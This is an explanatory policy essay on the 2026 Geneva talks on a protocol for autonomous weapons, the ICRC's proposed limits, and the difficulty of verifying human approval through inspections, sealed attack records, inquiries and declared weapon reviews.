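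Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that want a binding protocol. They argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist reported that the count also includes countries that were only open to negotiating.

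In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently predict or explain, and those that target people. It is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine would reliably detect that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The treaty would limit all other autonomous weapons in what they target, how widely and how long they search, and how they are used near civilians.

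The Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. The bus may be a lawful target that morning and full of civilians by evening, but a weapon that recognises only its shape could still attack it. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but negotiators removed it, and the August draft did not ban weapons that target people either. The Red Cross still urged governments to start negotiating from that draft, presumably because it feared there would otherwise be no text at all.

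### The agreement of 21 November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva that November for a review conference, held about every five years. The seven countries proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority supported them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it is unusually detailed.

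By Thursday evening, all the important terms were in dispute. On Friday, the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood. Overnight, that became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to all three terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

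The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Its members have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and the agreed wording does not require them to include any prohibition. They will make both decisions by consensus, so the United States or Russia can still block a binding text after two more years of work.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". It is some progress, since the group may now draft an instrument and not just its possible elements. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, which seems to describe more accurately what the majority had wanted and failed to get.

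The majority has other options. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a conference if at least 65 members agree, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, although they may be less willing to vote to bypass the United States and Russia. The conference would also have to agree on how to adopt a protocol. Governments could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties are stricter than anything consensus would have produced, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

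### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Suppose governments agreed that a human must approve every attack on people, and inspectors visited a base with 10,000 small drones. Inspectors could count missiles, which are large and hard to disguise, under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. They would learn very little from counting these drones, because two drones with the same camera, processor and warhead may differ only in a software setting. One setting makes the drone send the operator a picture and wait for approval, while the other makes it attack as soon as it recognises a target.

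Examining a drone's hardware can rule out onboard target selection only in the simplest models. A drone without a suitable processor cannot choose a target by itself, although a computer elsewhere could choose one for it. But many remotely controlled drones need a capable processor to navigate, or to keep following a target the operator selected before jamming cut the radio link.

The inspectors could ask to read the software. The army would have good reason to refuse, because the code would show an enemy how to fool the drone. If it agreed, the inspectors would still have to confirm that the drones ran the version they had read. They could calculate a digital fingerprint of that version and compare it with the fingerprints of the software on a random sample of drones. If all 100 drones in a sample matched, as many as 300 of the 10,000 could still be running different software, at the usual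 95 per cent confidence level. The army could also install different software on all of them after the inspectors left.

A test flight has similar limits. Inspectors could cut the radio link and see whether the drone attacked, but it might have an autonomous mode that the army did not switch on. Watching a real battle would not reveal such a mode either, because a drone diving at a truck looks the same whether a person or software chose the target. The dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya is an early example of this problem.

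Chemical weapons are much easier to inspect than autonomous weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans their possession, so a shell full of nerve agent breaks the treaty wherever inspectors find it. Members must declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit the sites, take samples and watch the destruction. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Nerve agents also leave traces that a laboratory can detect weeks after an attack. The rules under discussion in Geneva mainly concern how armies use autonomous weapons, so finding a drone that can attack without approval would not prove that anyone had broken them.

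Syria cheated even this system after joining in 2013. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Members may also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice. No member is known to have done so, probably because a demand would amount to a public accusation.

### Records, inquiries and declarations

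Since inspectors cannot rely on the hardware, most proposals would have them check how people used it. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw and when the operator approved it. A computer would turn the record into a short code and send only the code to an international body. Inspectors could learn nothing about the attack from the code, but changing any detail of the record would produce a different code. If someone questioned the attack years later, the army would hand over the record, and inspectors would recalculate the code to see whether anyone had altered the record.

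The seal cannot prove that the record was true to begin with. An army could program a computer to enter an "approval" for each attack, or leave some attacks unrecorded. A treaty could make leaving out attacks riskier by treating a missing record as evidence against the government, much as the Dutch court did when the state could not justify its bombing at Chora. To detect automatic approvals, inspectors would also have to watch an operator at work.

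Sealed records would be useful only if someone could demand them after an incident. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions established a body for this, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but it generally needs the consent of the countries involved. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The medical charity that ran the hospital asked for an inquiry and the commission offered its services, but the American and Afghan governments did not consent. The commission carried out its first inquiry only in 2017, more than 25 years after its creation. Governments that want inquiries into autonomous attacks would therefore have to agree to them before they know whose attack will be investigated.

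A third proposal is for governments to declare that they have carried out the legal review of new weapons required by Article 36 of the same Protocol. A useful declaration would include the type of weapon, the targets it may attack, any limits the lawyers imposed, and whether later software needed another review.

| Proposal | What it could establish | How a government could defeat it | Closest equivalent for chemical weapons |
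|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Nobody changed the record after the attack | Record a false approval, or record nothing | Seals and monitoring equipment at declared stores |
| Inquiry on demand | Whether the record, the wreckage and the witnesses agree | Refuse access or claim that the evidence is secret | Challenge inspection |
| Declared reviews | What the government says it approved, and with what limits | Carry out a careless review, or leave a weapon out | Declarations of stocks and factories, which inspectors then check |

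Declarations are the weakest form of verification, but they are the form governments are most likely to accept because they reveal few secrets. They would also be useful to people outside the treaty body. If a government had declared a missile unsuitable for use in towns, a reporter who found its fragments in a town could cite that declaration as well as describe the damage.

### Whether a treaty would restrain only the law-abiding

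The most common objection to a treaty is that it would bind only the countries that already have oversight at home. Reporters, auditors and perhaps judges would scrutinise a democracy that signed, while an authoritarian rival could sign, change a software setting and expect nobody to find out. Countries have broken or left weapons treaties before. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. ThePrint mentions that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia.

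The objection that rivals will cheat is strongest where following a rule means giving up a real military advantage. If jamming is so heavy that only autonomous drones get through, an army without them may lose to one that has them. The objection is much weaker against a duty to test weapons realistically and keep records, which also protects an army's own soldiers from faulty weapons. A rival's cheating also doesn't change an army's duties to civilians, since the laws of war do not let one side attack civilians because the other has.

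Supporters of a treaty can also reply that shared rules would give national overseers a definite standard to apply, such as a requirement for human approval of attacks on people or a cap on the area a weapon may search. Many overseers now lack such a standard. Pentagon reviewers have only the word "appropriate" to go by, German judges deferred to the American view of who counts as a fighter, and an AI company that agrees to "any lawful use" relies on the law to set the limits.

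This reply works only where overseers have some power and the country has joined the treaty. American ratification would need two-thirds of the Senate, and American courts would probably still decline to judge a strike abroad. The treaty might influence the United States more through its allies, whose parliaments could make compliance a condition of using their bases. In a country with no independent press, courts or legislature, the treaty would add only pressure from abroad, such as other members' refusal to sell components.

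For national overseers, precise wording in an international instrument may matter more than whether it is binding. A legislature can copy a clear voluntary limit into national law, but a binding duty to exercise "context appropriate human judgment and control", the phrase ThePrint quotes from an earlier draft, would leave overseers arguing about what is appropriate.
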